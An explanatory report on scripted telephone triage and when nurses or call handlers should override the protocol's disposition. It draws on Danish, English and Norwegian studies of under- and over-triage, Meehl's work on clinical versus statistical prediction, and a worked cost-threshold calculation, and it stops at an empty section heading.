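# When trained staff should follow or override scripted decisions: evidence from telephone triage

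## How scripted telephone triage works and where staff can depart from it

Telephone triage is deciding by telephone how urgently a caller needs care and from whom. Nurse advice lines, out-of-hours medical services and ambulance control rooms all do it. NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent medical problems, received 19.9 million calls in the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). Of the recommendations callers received, 12% were for an ambulance, 7% for a major emergency department, 43% for primary care and 9% for self-care.

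Telephone triage staff cannot examine the patient, and many services do not want them to rely on memory and experience alone. These services give staff a protocol, or script, which is a fixed set of questions and rules that turns a caller's answers into a recommended level of care, called the disposition. Decision-support software presents the questions and then displays the disposition. Staff can often override it by choosing a more urgent level of care (an upgrade) or a less urgent one (a downgrade). Services differ considerably in how much freedom they give staff to do this, and research has not settled how much is best.

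### A chest pain call from start to finish

In an invented example, a 42-year-old man calls his doctor's office in the United States on a weekday morning. He smokes, has had a cough for a week, and since last night has had pain in the left side of his chest that comes and goes. The nurse who answers uses the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, an American collection with about 260 protocols each for adults and children. ClearTriage's *Office-Hours Telephone Triage Protocols User's Guide 2024* (2024) describes the steps of such a call, and TriageLogic's *Chest Pain* (2015) contains the questions for this symptom.

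The nurse takes the man's name and age, asks briefly about chronic illness and medicines, and lets him describe the problem. The nurse aims to find the most serious symptom within about a minute. The man has chest pain and a cough. Chest pain is more dangerous, so the nurse opens the chest pain protocol and leaves the cough for later.

The questions run from the most to the least dangerous symptoms. A yes to any question in the top group, which covers severe difficulty breathing, fainting and visible sweat on the face, means an ambulance. Chest pain lasting more than five minutes also means an ambulance if the patient is over 50, is over 30 with a cardiac risk factor such as smoking or diabetes, has a history of heart disease, or describes the pain as crushing or heavy. The man reports mild, sharp pain in episodes of a few seconds, so the nurse moves on, first checking that no injury caused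 it, because injuries have their own protocol.

The next group sends the patient straight to an emergency department. It includes severe pain, pain in the shoulder, arm or jaw, any difficulty breathing, recent cocaine use, and several risk factors for a blood clot in the lungs, such as major surgery in the past month or a six-hour journey in the past two weeks. Dizziness, coughing up blood, and attacks that are growing worse or more frequent are one level lower, and call for an emergency department or, if the doctor agrees, an office visit. Fever, or intermittent pain that has gone on for more than three days, calls for a same-day appointment. The lowest level is home care, for mild pains that last a few seconds, and the man's answers put him there.

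If he had said yes to any question, the nurse would have stopped asking, because, according to ClearTriage, the doctor who examines the patient can take the rest of the history. A long run of questions is therefore usually a good sign.

The nurse tells the man that fleeting pains are generally not serious, that pain on coughing tends to come from the chest wall, and that it should pass within three days. The nurse also gives him call-back instructions, which are to ring again if the pain becomes severe or stays constant for more than five minutes, if he has trouble breathing or a fever, or if he gets worse in any way. These instructions are a safeguard because the disposition rests on a few minutes' conversation about a condition that may change. ClearTriage also tells nurses to worry about anyone who rings twice in twelve hours about the same problem, and to arrange a visit after a third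 call.

If one of the attacks had instead lasted ten minutes, the same protocol would send the man an ambulance, because he is over 30 and smokes.

### The main systems and who runs them

Bohm and Kurland (2018), in *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, divide the systems that ambulance services use into two types. In a scripted system, the call-taker reads out set questions. In a criteria-based system, the call-taker conducts the interview from experience and uses a list of criteria to decide the priority. This division works fairly well for telephone triage in general, though the protocols published by Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content, which clinics get through software companies such as ClearTriage, fall somewhere between the two types. Their questions and dispositions are fixed, but the users are mostly registered nurses, who may skip a question the caller has already answered and may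 ask the questions within one level of urgency in any order.

NHS Pathways is a much stricter script, because most of its users are trained call handlers without clinical qualifications. The Department of Health and Social Care owns it and NHS England runs it, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways*. It serves NHS 111 and, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*, half of England's ambulance services. Staff used it to triage 27.0 million calls in the twelve months to July 2026, and NHS England's *NHS Pathways monthly triage data* (2026) reports a median time of 320 seconds from the start of triage to the end of the advice in July.

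NHS England's *How it works* describes the software's three modules. The first covers consciousness, breathing, choking, fits and conditions that callers often name correctly themselves, such as a heart attack or stroke. A serious enough answer in this module triggers an ambulance with no further questions. The second module starts from a picture of the body and follows the main symptom, with each answer determining the next question. Only clinicians can open the third, which they use to check a call handler's assessment or to take over a call that has become too complicated.

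Ambulance services in many countries use the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS). According to Priority Dispatch Corp's *PDC Executive Summary*, the company is the system's sole owner and the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch sets its standards. Fraizer, in *Localized Approach*, counts 2,025 centres in 59 countries using the wider family of protocols, which also covers police and fire calls. A dispatcher, who assesses emergency calls and sends ambulances, asks scripted questions that lead to a code. Local ambulance authorities decide the response for each code. *Does The MPDS Over-Triage?* (Scott and Clawson, 2026) describes a code for patients aged 35 or over with chest pain and no other cardiac symptom. Its generic response is one advanced ambulance without lights and sirens. Clammy skin or a previous heart attack raises the code, and the accepted practice is then an immediate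 response with lights and sirens.

In Copenhagen, emergency dispatchers are nurses and paramedics who use the criteria-based Danish Index for Emergency Care. *Why and when citizens call for emergency help* (Møller, Ersbøll and colleagues, 2015) describes how they use it. The dispatcher asks what has happened and whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, picks one of 38 main categories, asks further questions from that category and assigns a priority from A (most urgent) to E. The software then suggests a response. Local rules make the index mandatory, but a dispatcher can bypass it and assign a response directly, for example when the caller hangs up. Of 211,193 calls over two years, a fifth had no complete code. Among the calls that Møller and colleagues could analyse, the most common category was "Unclear problem", at 19%.

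Researchers can count departures from a strict script fairly easily, because each one contradicts a displayed result. Departures from a criteria-based guide are harder to count, because staff exercise much of their judgement before there is any result to contradict.

### Where judgement enters

Adherence means using the right protocol, asking its questions, recording the answers correctly and accepting its disposition. Even a nurse who adheres perfectly must decide which protocol to open, how to interpret each answer, whether to accept the disposition, and whether to ask somebody else.

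Staff choose a protocol early in the call, and that choice can determine everything that follows. In the invented call, the cough protocol would have led to different questions. ClearTriage warns that choosing the wrong protocol can cause serious errors. It estimates that 5 to 10% of calls need two protocols, and in those calls the caller gets the more urgent of the two dispositions. The initial complaint may not reveal an emergency. Bohm and Kurland cite a study of strokes in Salt Lake City in which more than one patient in ten entered the system under the complaint "sick person" and about another one in ten as a fall. In NHS Pathways, a call handler who cannot identify a main or worst symptom should seek clinical advice.

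The nurse then has to interpret the caller's answers. Callers rarely time their pain, so the nurse must decide whether "it comes and goes, a few minutes maybe" means more or less than five minutes. The nurse must also decide whether a man who gave up cigarettes three weeks ago counts as a smoker. The protocol's wording requires judgment too. The chest pain protocol lists "All other patients with chest pain" under same-day appointments, above the home care entry, so a nurse who followed the list literally would never recommend home care to anyone with chest pain.

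Some scripted questions require the nurse's judgement. The chest pain protocol includes an ambulance disposition for a patient who sounds to the nurse like a life-threatening emergency, and an urgent one for a patient who sounds very sick or weak. A nurse who sends someone in because of how he sounds may therefore be following the script exactly. This makes overrides hard to count, because one service may record the decision as adherence while another, with no such question in its script, would record it as an upgrade.

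Once the script gives a disposition, nurses have more freedom to raise its urgency than to lower it. ClearTriage lets nurses upgrade whenever they are concerned, and callers can also ask for an upgrade. Nurses generally should not downgrade on their own, partly for legal reasons, and should take such cases to a doctor. The operators of the Medical Priority Dispatch System want every departure recorded. *Green vs Yellow*, in IAED Journal, recommends that dispatchers document the reason and that reviewers look at each such call, which they can find easily because its code ends in zero. It also acknowledges that protocols rest on probabilities and that unusual circumstances sometimes justify an override.

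When staff disagree with the script, the usual remedy is to ask a colleague. This is a large part of the service in England, where a clinician or clinical adviser assessed 45% of the calls that NHS 111 triaged in 2025/26. But a call handler who does not notice that a call is odd will not refer it, so this safeguard depends partly on the judgement it is meant to support.

### Measuring whether the decision was right

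Under-triage means giving a caller a less urgent disposition than their condition required, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one. A hypothetical group of 1,000 callers, 50 of whom have an emergency, can illustrate both.

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent disposition | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Less urgent disposition | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

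Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that received an urgent disposition, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that received a less urgent one, here 760 of 950, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of urgent dispositions that turned out to be emergencies, here 40 of 230, or 17%. This is low because emergencies are rare, and it does not mean that the triage was careless. Real services show the same pattern. In a British study of 469,400 emergency calls that Bohm and Kurland include, NHS Pathways had a sensitivity of 75.9% and a specificity of 98.6% for cardiac arrest, but only 26.8% of the calls it flagged were cardiac arrests.

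Under-triage percentages need more care because they depend on the denominator. The ten missed callers in the table are 20% of the emergencies, 1.3% of the less urgent dispositions and 1% of all calls, and researchers have used more than one of these denominators. Bohm and Kurland's review reports under-triage of 4.6% in a Swiss study and 19.7% in a study of London's Air Ambulance. The Swiss figure matches the share of low-priority cases that proved serious, while the London figure matches the share of serious injuries that dispatchers missed, so we can't conclude from them that the Swiss service was safer.

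Studies also differ in how they decide afterwards whether a call was an emergency. Some use the hospital diagnosis and others the ambulance crew's opinion. Scott and Clawson object to using the crew's opinion because a patient can be confused during the call and fully alert when the crew arrives, which makes a reasonable response to a real risk look like over-triage. They are defending their own system, but their point seems right, and it applies to any study that judges a telephone decision by what someone found later.

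### Meehl's case for the formula, and the broken leg

The general argument for following a script is older than triage software. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared predictions made by experts weighing the facts about a person by judgement with predictions made by combining those facts mechanically, using a formula or table. The studies then available favoured the mechanical method. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, judges that this conclusion "has stood up extremely well". In his 1996 preface, excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cites 136 studies from many fields, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinician.

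The usual explanation is consistency. A formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, whereas the weight a person gives it varies with tiredness or the memory of a recent bad case. People also give weight to facts that don't help predict the outcome.

This supports telephone protocols, though less directly than it may seem. A protocol combines answers mechanically, which is what Meehl meant by statistical prediction. But ClearTriage describes authors who review new research every year and revise the questions accordingly, which is different from fitting the weights to the outcomes of past calls. A nurse also hears things that may never reach the software, such as a pause for breath in the middle of a sentence. The fairest of Meehl's comparisons gave the clinician and the formula the same facts. Finally, a formula's good record holds only within its validated scope, meaning the patients,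 inputs, outcomes and uses for which somebody has tested it and found it adequate.

Meehl allowed for exceptions, now called "broken-leg" cases after his example. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick to the prediction, however good the formula's record, because the formula doesn't take injuries into account. Meehl was still wary of the example. A broken leg is rare, easy to verify and close to decisive, and he thought that clinicians who were free to make exceptions would find far too many.

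In triage, the counterpart of the broken leg is an atypical case, a patient whose decisive feature is missing from the protocol's questions or weighted incorrectly. The chest pain protocol offers a possible example. Its background notes list cancer among the risk factors for a clot in the lungs, but its questions cover only surgery, fractures, bed rest, travel and previous clots. The questions alone would send a caller under treatment for cancer who has brief, mild chest pains and no other symptom to home care. A nurse who deferred to the script would follow that disposition despite disagreeing with it. But cancer is weaker evidence than the broken leg, because it raises the chance of a clot without coming close to proving one. Most of the cues that tempt a nurse to override are of this weaker kind.

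### When a cue justifies an upgrade

Whether a weak cue is enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let a needless urgent referral cost 1 unit and a missed emergency cost R units, and let p be the chance that the caller has an emergency. Choosing the less urgent option costs p × R on average, and choosing the urgent one costs (1 − p) × 1. The urgent option is therefore the better choice when

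p > 1 / (1 + R).

This is a simple form of the threshold that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced in 1975 for treatment decisions. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea to other decisions, including referral to a higher level of care. One can also work backwards from a threshold to the relative harm it implies. In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a threshold of 10% means treating a missed case as nine times as harmful as a needless intervention, and a threshold of 25% means treating it as three times as harmful.

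If R is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.76%. Suppose that 1% of callers whose answers lead to home care have an emergency. That is below the threshold, so following the script is right for the group as a whole. Now suppose the nurse notices something that the questions did not cover, and it multiplies the odds of an emergency by five. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 5 to 99, a probability of 4.81%, which is just enough to justify the upgrade. In a group at 0.1% risk, the cue would have to multiply the odds by about fifty.

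A nurse can therefore be right to upgrade a call because of a cue even when the caller is still about 95% likely to be fine. Most such upgrades will look needless afterwards, so a service that judged its nurses by how often their upgraded calls turned out to be emergencies would discourage them from making good upgrades.

The same calculation applies to downgrades. For callers at 10% risk, a reassuring fact that cuts the odds by a little more than half would bring them below the 4.8% threshold. A ban on downgrading therefore needs a justification beyond the rule itself, such as legal exposure or doubts about whether staff can recognise reassuring facts over the telephone.

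Those doubts apply in both directions, because the rule works only if staff can judge such cues. If the nurse believes a cue multiplies the odds by five when it only doubles them, the caller's risk is about 2% and the upgrade does more harm than good. The nurse must also avoid counting anything twice. For example, being 55 is a reason for concern about chest pain, but the protocol has already taken it into account. R is a value judgement, and it falls when ambulances are scarce and a needless dispatch delays somebody who needs one.

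### How good the evidence is

Research on how well telephone triage works is limited. Bohm and Kurland found 18 studies of dispatch accuracy published between 2012 and 2017 that met their criteria, and rated the overall evidence as low or very low. They used GRADE, a standard scheme for rating confidence in a body of research, which gives lower ratings to studies based on existing records, as most of these were. They could not pool the results because the studies differed too much. One of the few studies relevant to chest pain found that Swedish dispatchers using a criteria-based system gave the right priority to 82.6% of callers who had an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related condition).

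A later review for Ireland's Health Research Board also found only weak evidence. In *Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage for appropriate emergency department attendances*, Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) screened 10,687 records and kept 14 studies, only one of them a randomised trial. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome. Some individual findings are reassuring. Among young adults with chest pain who were directed to care less urgent than an ambulance or emergency department, 0.02% died within seven days. For callers aged 36 and over who were given similar advice, 0.2% died within thirty days. But deaths are a crude measure because they exclude missed heart attacks that patients survive.

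Poots, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and 'best-fit' framework synthesis of contributory factors*, reviewed 96 articles on the safety of telephone triage in primary care and found that few of them defined safety. Most measured whether the advice was "appropriate", often in the opinion of a doctor or an expert panel. In an earlier review that they cite, the share of safe calls ranged from 46% to 97%, with lower figures for more urgent symptoms and for high-risk simulated patients. Few of the 96 articles used data from real incidents or near misses, so the research provides little evidence about calls in which the script, or the person using it, went badly wrong.

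## Danish helplines in 2016: nurses with software compared with doctors without it

In Denmark, people who want to see a doctor in the evening or at the weekend generally have to telephone first. In 2016, in four of the country's five regions, a general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) took the call and decided what the caller needed without decision-support software. The Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, had replaced this arrangement in January 2014 with Medical Helpline 1813, where nurses answer most calls and must use such software. Researchers could therefore compare the two systems on real calls, whereas most earlier studies had used written cases, simulated patients or patient records.

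*Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,294 calls recorded in November and December 2016. GPs in the Central Denmark Region handled 423, nurses at 1813 handled 430, and doctors at 1813 handled 441. The 1813 doctors came from specialities such as paediatrics, surgery and internal medicine, and only a few were GPs. They could choose whether to use the software. A panel of 24 doctors with telephone triage experience listened to the recordings and judged whether each caller had received the right level of care.

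The software was a local product. *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage* describes it as a guide based on symptoms and their intensity, and notes that it "has not been validated". The nurses' results with it may not apply to NHS Pathways or the Schmitt-Thompson protocols.

### Choosing, masking and rating the calls

The researchers drew the calls at random, keeping the usual mix of weekdays, weekends and times of day. They left out calls that a listener could not judge fairly, such as those with poor sound, a caller who was not with the patient, or a caller who spoke neither Danish nor English. These exclusions made the comparison cleaner but also removed some of the calls most likely to go wrong. In *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017) link under-triage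 in the Capital Region to poor communication and to callers describing their symptoms in unexpected ways.

Three medical students masked the recordings by beeping out anything that revealed the patient's identity, the service or the profession of the person answering. Each call then went at random to one rater, so every rater heard all three groups. The masking was probably incomplete, because beeping out words such as "nurse" doesn't hide a long run of scripted questions.

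The raters used the Assessment of Quality in Telephone Triage, a tool with 24 items. Most items are ratings from 1 to 5 of how well the nurse or doctor did one thing, such as asking about medicines. The item on the final decision runs from 1 (severe under-triage) through 4 (optimal) to 7 (severe over-triage). The study's main figures include only ratings of 1 or 2 as under-triage and 6 or 7 as over-triage, so they leave out decisions that were slightly too low or too high. Only a rating of 1 meant a risk of severe consequences, so many of the under-triaged callers were in much less danger than someone with a missed heart attack.

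### What the raters found

| | GPs, no software | Nurses, software required | Other doctors, software optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 7.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Over-triage | 4.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Mean call length | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 1 s |

Nurses were about half as likely as GPs to under-triage (relative risk 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.93) and about twice as likely to over-triage (relative risk 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.73).

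When Graversen and colleagues counted slight errors too, the nurses' error rate was a little higher than the GPs', but a larger share of the nurses' errors were on the side of caution. Under-triage was 17.8% for GPs, 10.3% for nurses and 17.8% for the other doctors, and over-triage was 11%, 23% and 20%, respectively. By subtraction, the raters judged the decision exactly right in about 71% of the GPs' calls, 67% of the nurses' and 62% of the other doctors'.

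Nurses did better than GPs at finding out what was wrong. Raters judged them poor at identifying the problem and how it had developed in 20% of calls, compared with 30% for GPs. The figures for asking all the essential questions were 28% and 36%, and for asking about medical history and medicines, where relevant, 40% and 50%. Nurses were also more likely to ask to speak to the patient when someone else rang, though this item applied to little more than a hundred of the nurses' and GPs' calls.

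Nurses and GPs did not differ clearly in how well they prioritised the symptoms once they had heard them (26% and 28% poor), or in how well they recognised and acted on possibly life-threatening signs (37% and 43%). This is roughly what one would expect if a script mainly helps people remember what to ask. But nurses who had to use the software still missed essential questions in more than a quarter of their calls, in the raters' opinion. Either they skipped questions, or the software left out some that the raters considered essential.

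### The trade-off per 1,000 calls

In 1,000 calls, the GPs would under-triage 73 callers and over-triage 43. The nurses would under-triage 37 and over-triage 91. Choosing the nurses' pattern therefore means 36 fewer under-triaged callers and 48 more over-triaged ones. Let w be the harm of one under-triage, measured in over-triages, like R in the break-even rule for a single call. The nurses' pattern is preferable when

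36w > 48, or w > 1.33.

The next table adds up the total harm per 1,000 calls for three values of w.

| Harm of one under-triage (w) | GPs | Nurses | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 128 | 143 |
| 5 | 408 | 276 | 387 |
| 20 | 1,503 | 831 | 1,302 |

Most people would probably set w well above 1.33. A needless visit takes up the patient's evening and one of the service's appointments, while an under-triaged patient may be at home with a serious condition.

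However, the figure of 1.33 is uncertain because it depends on few events. Among the GPs' and nurses' calls, the raters found only 44 clinically relevant under-triages and 54 over-triages. At the cautious end of the confidence interval, nurses would spare only about 5 callers per 1,000 from under-triage. If they still over-triaged 48 more, w would have to be nearly 10. That is still reasonable for a missed emergency, but perhaps not for the milder under-triages included in the total.

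The answer also changes when urgent care is full. Christiansen, Zoch-Lesniak and colleagues (2026), in *Telephone triage in urgent unscheduled primary care in 16 European countries*, list treatment delays and adverse health outcomes among the consequences of pressure on services. Compared with the GPs, the nurses gave about 84 more callers per 1,000 a higher level of care, 36 of them rightly and 48 needlessly. If there are no free places, each of the 84 displaces somebody else. Let d be the chance that the displaced person needed the place and is harmed as much as an under-triaged caller would be. The nurses' pattern is now preferable only when

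36w > 48 + 84dw.

If d is 10%, w must be above about 1.7, and if d is 25%, it must be above 3.2. Once d reaches about 43% (36 divided by 84), no value of w is high enough, because the extra referrals deprive at least as many people of necessary care as they help. A clinic can keep d low if it reassesses patients on arrival and sees the sickest first, but not if it works strictly in order of arrival.

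The nurses' calls were 107 seconds longer than the GPs' on average, which adds about 30 hours of staff time per 1,000 calls. *Do callers to out-of-hours care misuse an option to jump the phone queue?* reports a mean wait of 153 seconds at 1813 and 71 seconds at the GP service, though staffing and demand may explain much of that gap.

### Was it the software?

Graversen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the software, the staff's education, their personalities or the organisation produced the differences, because the two services differed in all of these at once. The GPs earned a fee for each service, while 1813 paid its staff by the hour. The nurses had taken a six-week introductory course, and 1813 regularly audited their calls. The GPs referred patients to their own cooperative's clinics, while 1813 sent them to hospital emergency departments. A GP may well be less willing to refer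 a patient whom a colleague will have to see that night.

Unlike the GPs, nurses could also pass a difficult call to a doctor. The raters heard only the nurse's part of such a call and could rate it as optimal if the nurse was right to pass it on. Some of the nurses' advantage on under-triage may therefore come from this option rather than the script.

The other doctors at 1813 provide a partial check on the software's effect, because they shared the nurses' employer, region and hourly pay. Their over-triage rate (8.2%) was close to the nurses' (9.1%) and about twice the GPs', which suggests that much of the extra caution came from the organisation rather than the software. Their under-triage rate (6.1%) was closer to the GPs' than to the nurses'. The software may have prevented under-triage among the nurses, but their training, audits or option to pass calls on would explain the difference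 equally well. The gap between the nurses and these doctors is also small enough to be due to chance, and some of the doctors may have been using the software themselves.

The ratings are another weak point. *Quality of out-of-hours telephone triage by general practitioners and nurses* (Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the tool in which three raters assessed each of 24 calls. Agreement on the exact rating of the final decision was only 50%. Grouping the ratings into under-triage, roughly right and over-triage raised agreement to 89%, but most calls fall into the middle group, so raters would often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.36. The main study used one rater per call, so it could not average out such disagreements. However, random disagreement usually makes two groups look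 more alike, so it is unlikely to explain the nurses' lower under-triage.

Favouritism among the raters is more worrying. The panel had sixteen GPs, eight 1813 doctors and no nurses. The GPs tended to rate GPs' calls more kindly, and the 1813 doctors did the same for their own colleagues. When Graversen and colleagues adjusted for this, the results generally moved in the nurses' favour. The finding on under-triage is therefore more credible than it would be from a neutral panel, since the nurses did well despite the raters' bias. The finding on over-triage is less credible, because GPs are used to handling such problems by telephone and may call a referral needless for that reason alone.

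Finally, nobody checked what happened to the callers. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, which covers England, uses hospital admission within 24 hours of the call as one of its two measures of potential under-triage. Graversen and colleagues cite two large randomised trials in which nurse-led triage caused no more deaths or hospital admissions than triage by GPs. Those results are reassuring about nurses, but they don't show what the nurses' software contributed.

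The study also does not show when to override a script, because the raters judged the nurse's final decision and not the software's recommendation. The results would look the same whether the nurses did well because they accepted the recommendations or because they knew when to reject them.

### Studies that come closer

To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need staff of one profession with the same training, pay and referral options, and would have to randomly assign shifts or calls to use it. They would also need to record both the software's recommendation and the final disposition, have several people rate each call, and follow the patients afterwards. By the standard formula, they would need about 625 calls in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in under-triage from 7.3% to 3.7%, and more if a few nurses handled many calls each. Even then, nurses who had used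 the software for years would remember many of its questions when working without it.

Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, returned to the same two services and added 405 calls about abdominal pain in adults aged 30 or over. Causes of such pain range from indigestion to a ruptured artery. Nurses again had about half the GPs' risk of under-triage (0.47) and now almost four times their risk of over-triage (3.93). If the two groups of calls were about equal in size, the break-even weight is about 1.2, close to the figure for ordinary calls. The pattern therefore extends to a riskier group of patients, but the services still differed in profession, organisation and software together, so the study does not separate their effects.

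An older Dutch study compared staff of the same profession. *Call-duration and triage decisions in out of hours cooperatives* (Ong, Post and colleagues, 2008) compared trained assistants in Tilburg, who used an expert system, with trained assistants in Groningen, who did not. Calls in Tilburg were 0.7 minutes longer on average, less than half the gap between the Danish nurses and GPs. The Tilburg assistants dealt with 49% of calls themselves, against 39% in Groningen, but they consulted a GP during 21% of calls, against 4%, which may explain the difference. The study did not assess whether the decisions were right.

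The closest evidence comes from a Norwegian experiment. In *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation*, Fotland, Berge and colleagues (2026) had 22 nurses handle 15 simulated cases with their usual tools. Five months later, the nurses handled the same cases with a prototype that used AI to suggest questions. A rater scored each call with the Danish tool without knowing which round it came from. The share of optimal decisions rose from 69% to 75%, a change that could easily be due to chance, and calls took about as long as before. The score for overall medical quality rose slightly, from 6.83 to 7.16 out of 10.

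The nurses' usual tools already included decision support, so even this study did not compare software with no software. The prototype also left the disposition entirely to the nurse. Its developers had trained it on the same 15 cases, which should have improved its results, and without a control group some of the improvement may be due to practice. Nurses became clearly worse at one task, finding out where the patient was. The prototype neither suggested this question nor provided a field for the answer. The nurses had received the same instructions about location in both rounds, so Fotland and colleagues suspect that the on-screen prompts drew attention away from the missing question.

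## English nurses using the same software and reaching different decisions

The Danish studies treated nurses with software as one group, so they do not show how much those nurses differed from one another. Research on NHS Direct gives a better idea of that variation. NHS Direct was the English helpline that NHS 111 replaced, and it closed in March 2014, according to *A qualitative study of employees' opinions on establishing a generic call-centre*. Its nurses advised callers on any health problem at any hour and had to use decision-support software whenever possible.

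In *Do different types of nurses give different triage decisions in NHS Direct?*, O'Cathain, Nicholl and colleagues (2004) analysed 60,794 calls handled by 296 nurses. They found that the decision depended a great deal on which nurse answered, which suggests that the script left room for discretion.

### From 22% to 60%

The nurses advised self-care in 40% of the calls. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex and the time of the call, O'Cathain and colleagues found that a nurse at the 10th centile advised self-care in 22% of calls and a nurse at the 90th centile in 60%.

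Chance explains little of this variation. The nurses handled an average of about 205 calls each, so if they all had the same underlying rate of 40%, chance alone would have put the 10th and 90th centiles at about 36% and 44%.

Differences between callers are a more serious possibility, because the adjustment did not account for symptoms. But Smith, Valsecchi and colleagues (2006) report in *New Knowledge and New Constraints* that NHS Direct did not reserve particular kinds of call for specialists. Even calls about children, 40% of the total, went to nurses of all backgrounds. Nurses at the same site should therefore have heard a similar mix of symptoms across 200 calls, though nurses in different parts of the country may not have.

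The nurses also did not all have the same software. *Nurses' views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct* (O'Cathain, Sampson and colleagues, 2004) describes the three systems that the sites used in 2000. Two produced a recommendation, while the third prompted questions and highlighted critical symptoms but left the disposition to the nurse. The share of calls ending in self-care was 31%, 37% or 44%, depending on the system.

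A rough calculation suggests that most of the variation was between nurses who used the same software. If the nurses' rates followed a bell curve, a range of 22% to 60% between the 10th and 90th centiles implies a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Differences between the systems would then account for about an eighth of the variance between nurses if a third of the nurses used each system, and for less than a fifth however the nurses were divided.

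Clinical experience explained some of the variation between nurses. Those with more than 20 years of it advised self-care in 42% of calls, compared with 36% for those with less than ten years (odds ratio 1.41, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.78). This six-point difference is much smaller than the differences between individual nurses, which often exceeded 30 points. O'Cathain and colleagues found no evidence that a nurse's sex, hospital or community background, or length of service at NHS Direct made a difference. Based on their interviews, they proposed, as a hypothesis for later research, that nurses' attitudes to risk might matter.

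In an earlier experiment, *NHS Direct: consistency of triage outcomes*, O'Cathain, Webber and colleagues (2003) presented the same 119 scenarios, which they had written based on low-priority ambulance calls, to nurses at four centres. The nurses often gave different advice for identical cases, and their agreement was only "fair", with a kappa of 0.375. Because each centre used different software, the experiment does not show how much of the variation came from the nurses and how much from the software.

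### Nurses who had to open the software but not follow it

The ESTEEM trial tested telephone triage for patients who rang their general practice to ask for a same-day appointment. It ran from March 2011 to March 2013 and included 20,990 patients at 42 English practices, according to The Hospitalist's *Less confident nurses more likely to elevate triage level*. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to triage by a GP, triage by a nurse with decision-support software, or its usual arrangements. Compared with usual care, nurse triage increased contacts with the practice over the next 28 days by 48%, and GP triage by 33%. The cost of care stayed about the same.

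In *The effect of nurses' preparedness and nurse practitioner status*, Varley, Warren and colleagues (2016) studied the nurses from this trial. All 45 had taken the same training course and passed a proficiency test on the software. They had to open it for every call but were free to ignore its advice. Thirty-five completed a questionnaire about their background.

The nurses recommended follow-up at the practice, by telephone or in person, for 3,842 of 4,474 patients (86%). Most patients therefore had another contact after the triage call, which helps to explain why contacts rose. The lowest rate for any nurse was 63%, among 104 patients, and two nurses recommended follow-up for everyone. Chance could easily explain the 100% rate of one of those two, who had only 18 patients, but not the 63% rate. After accounting for differences between nurses, Varley and colleagues found very little variation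 between practices.

Their analysis links three characteristics of the nurses to how often the nurses recommended follow-up. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that nurses with the characteristic recommended follow-up less often. All the figures are adjusted for features of the patients and practices.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio, considered alone (95% CI) | Odds ratio, all three together (95% CI) |
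|---|---|---|
| Nurse practitioner rather than practice nurse | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.82) | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.49) |
| Felt less than very well prepared | 2.89 (1.65 to 5.07) | 3.17 (1.81 to 5.55) |
| Able to prescribe medicines | 0.59 (0.33 to 1.05) | 3.15 (1.21 to 8.16) |

The preparedness result is the more robust of the two main findings, because it hardly changes when the other characteristics are included. If a nurse who felt very well prepared recommended follow-up for 80% of her patients, a similar nurse who felt less prepared would recommend it for about 93%, based on an odds ratio of 3.17. Feeling prepared was also more closely related to follow-up than triage experience was.

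However, the nurses answered the questionnaire after doing triage in the trial, so their answers may partly reflect how the calls went. A nurse who had found the work difficult may have concluded that her earlier experience had prepared her badly.

The odds ratio of 0.19 for nurse practitioners should be interpreted more cautiously. Nurse practitioners have extra training and can diagnose and treat patients independently. All eight in the study could prescribe, but only three of the 27 practice nurses could, so separating the effect of the job from the effect of prescribing depends heavily on those three. Multiplying 0.19 by the odds ratio for prescribing (3.15) gives about 0.6 for a nurse practitioner compared with a practice nurse who cannot prescribe and feels equally prepared, which is a much smaller difference than 0.19 suggests.

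Years of experience made no clear difference here, unlike at NHS Direct. But 31 of the 35 nurses had at least ten years' experience, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of inexperience.

The trial did not record the clinical content of the calls, so Varley and colleagues could not judge whether the nurses' advice was appropriate or how much of the variation came from how they used the software. A nurse with a follow-up rate of 63% may have overridden the software often or entered the answers differently.

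### How nurses get the disposition they want

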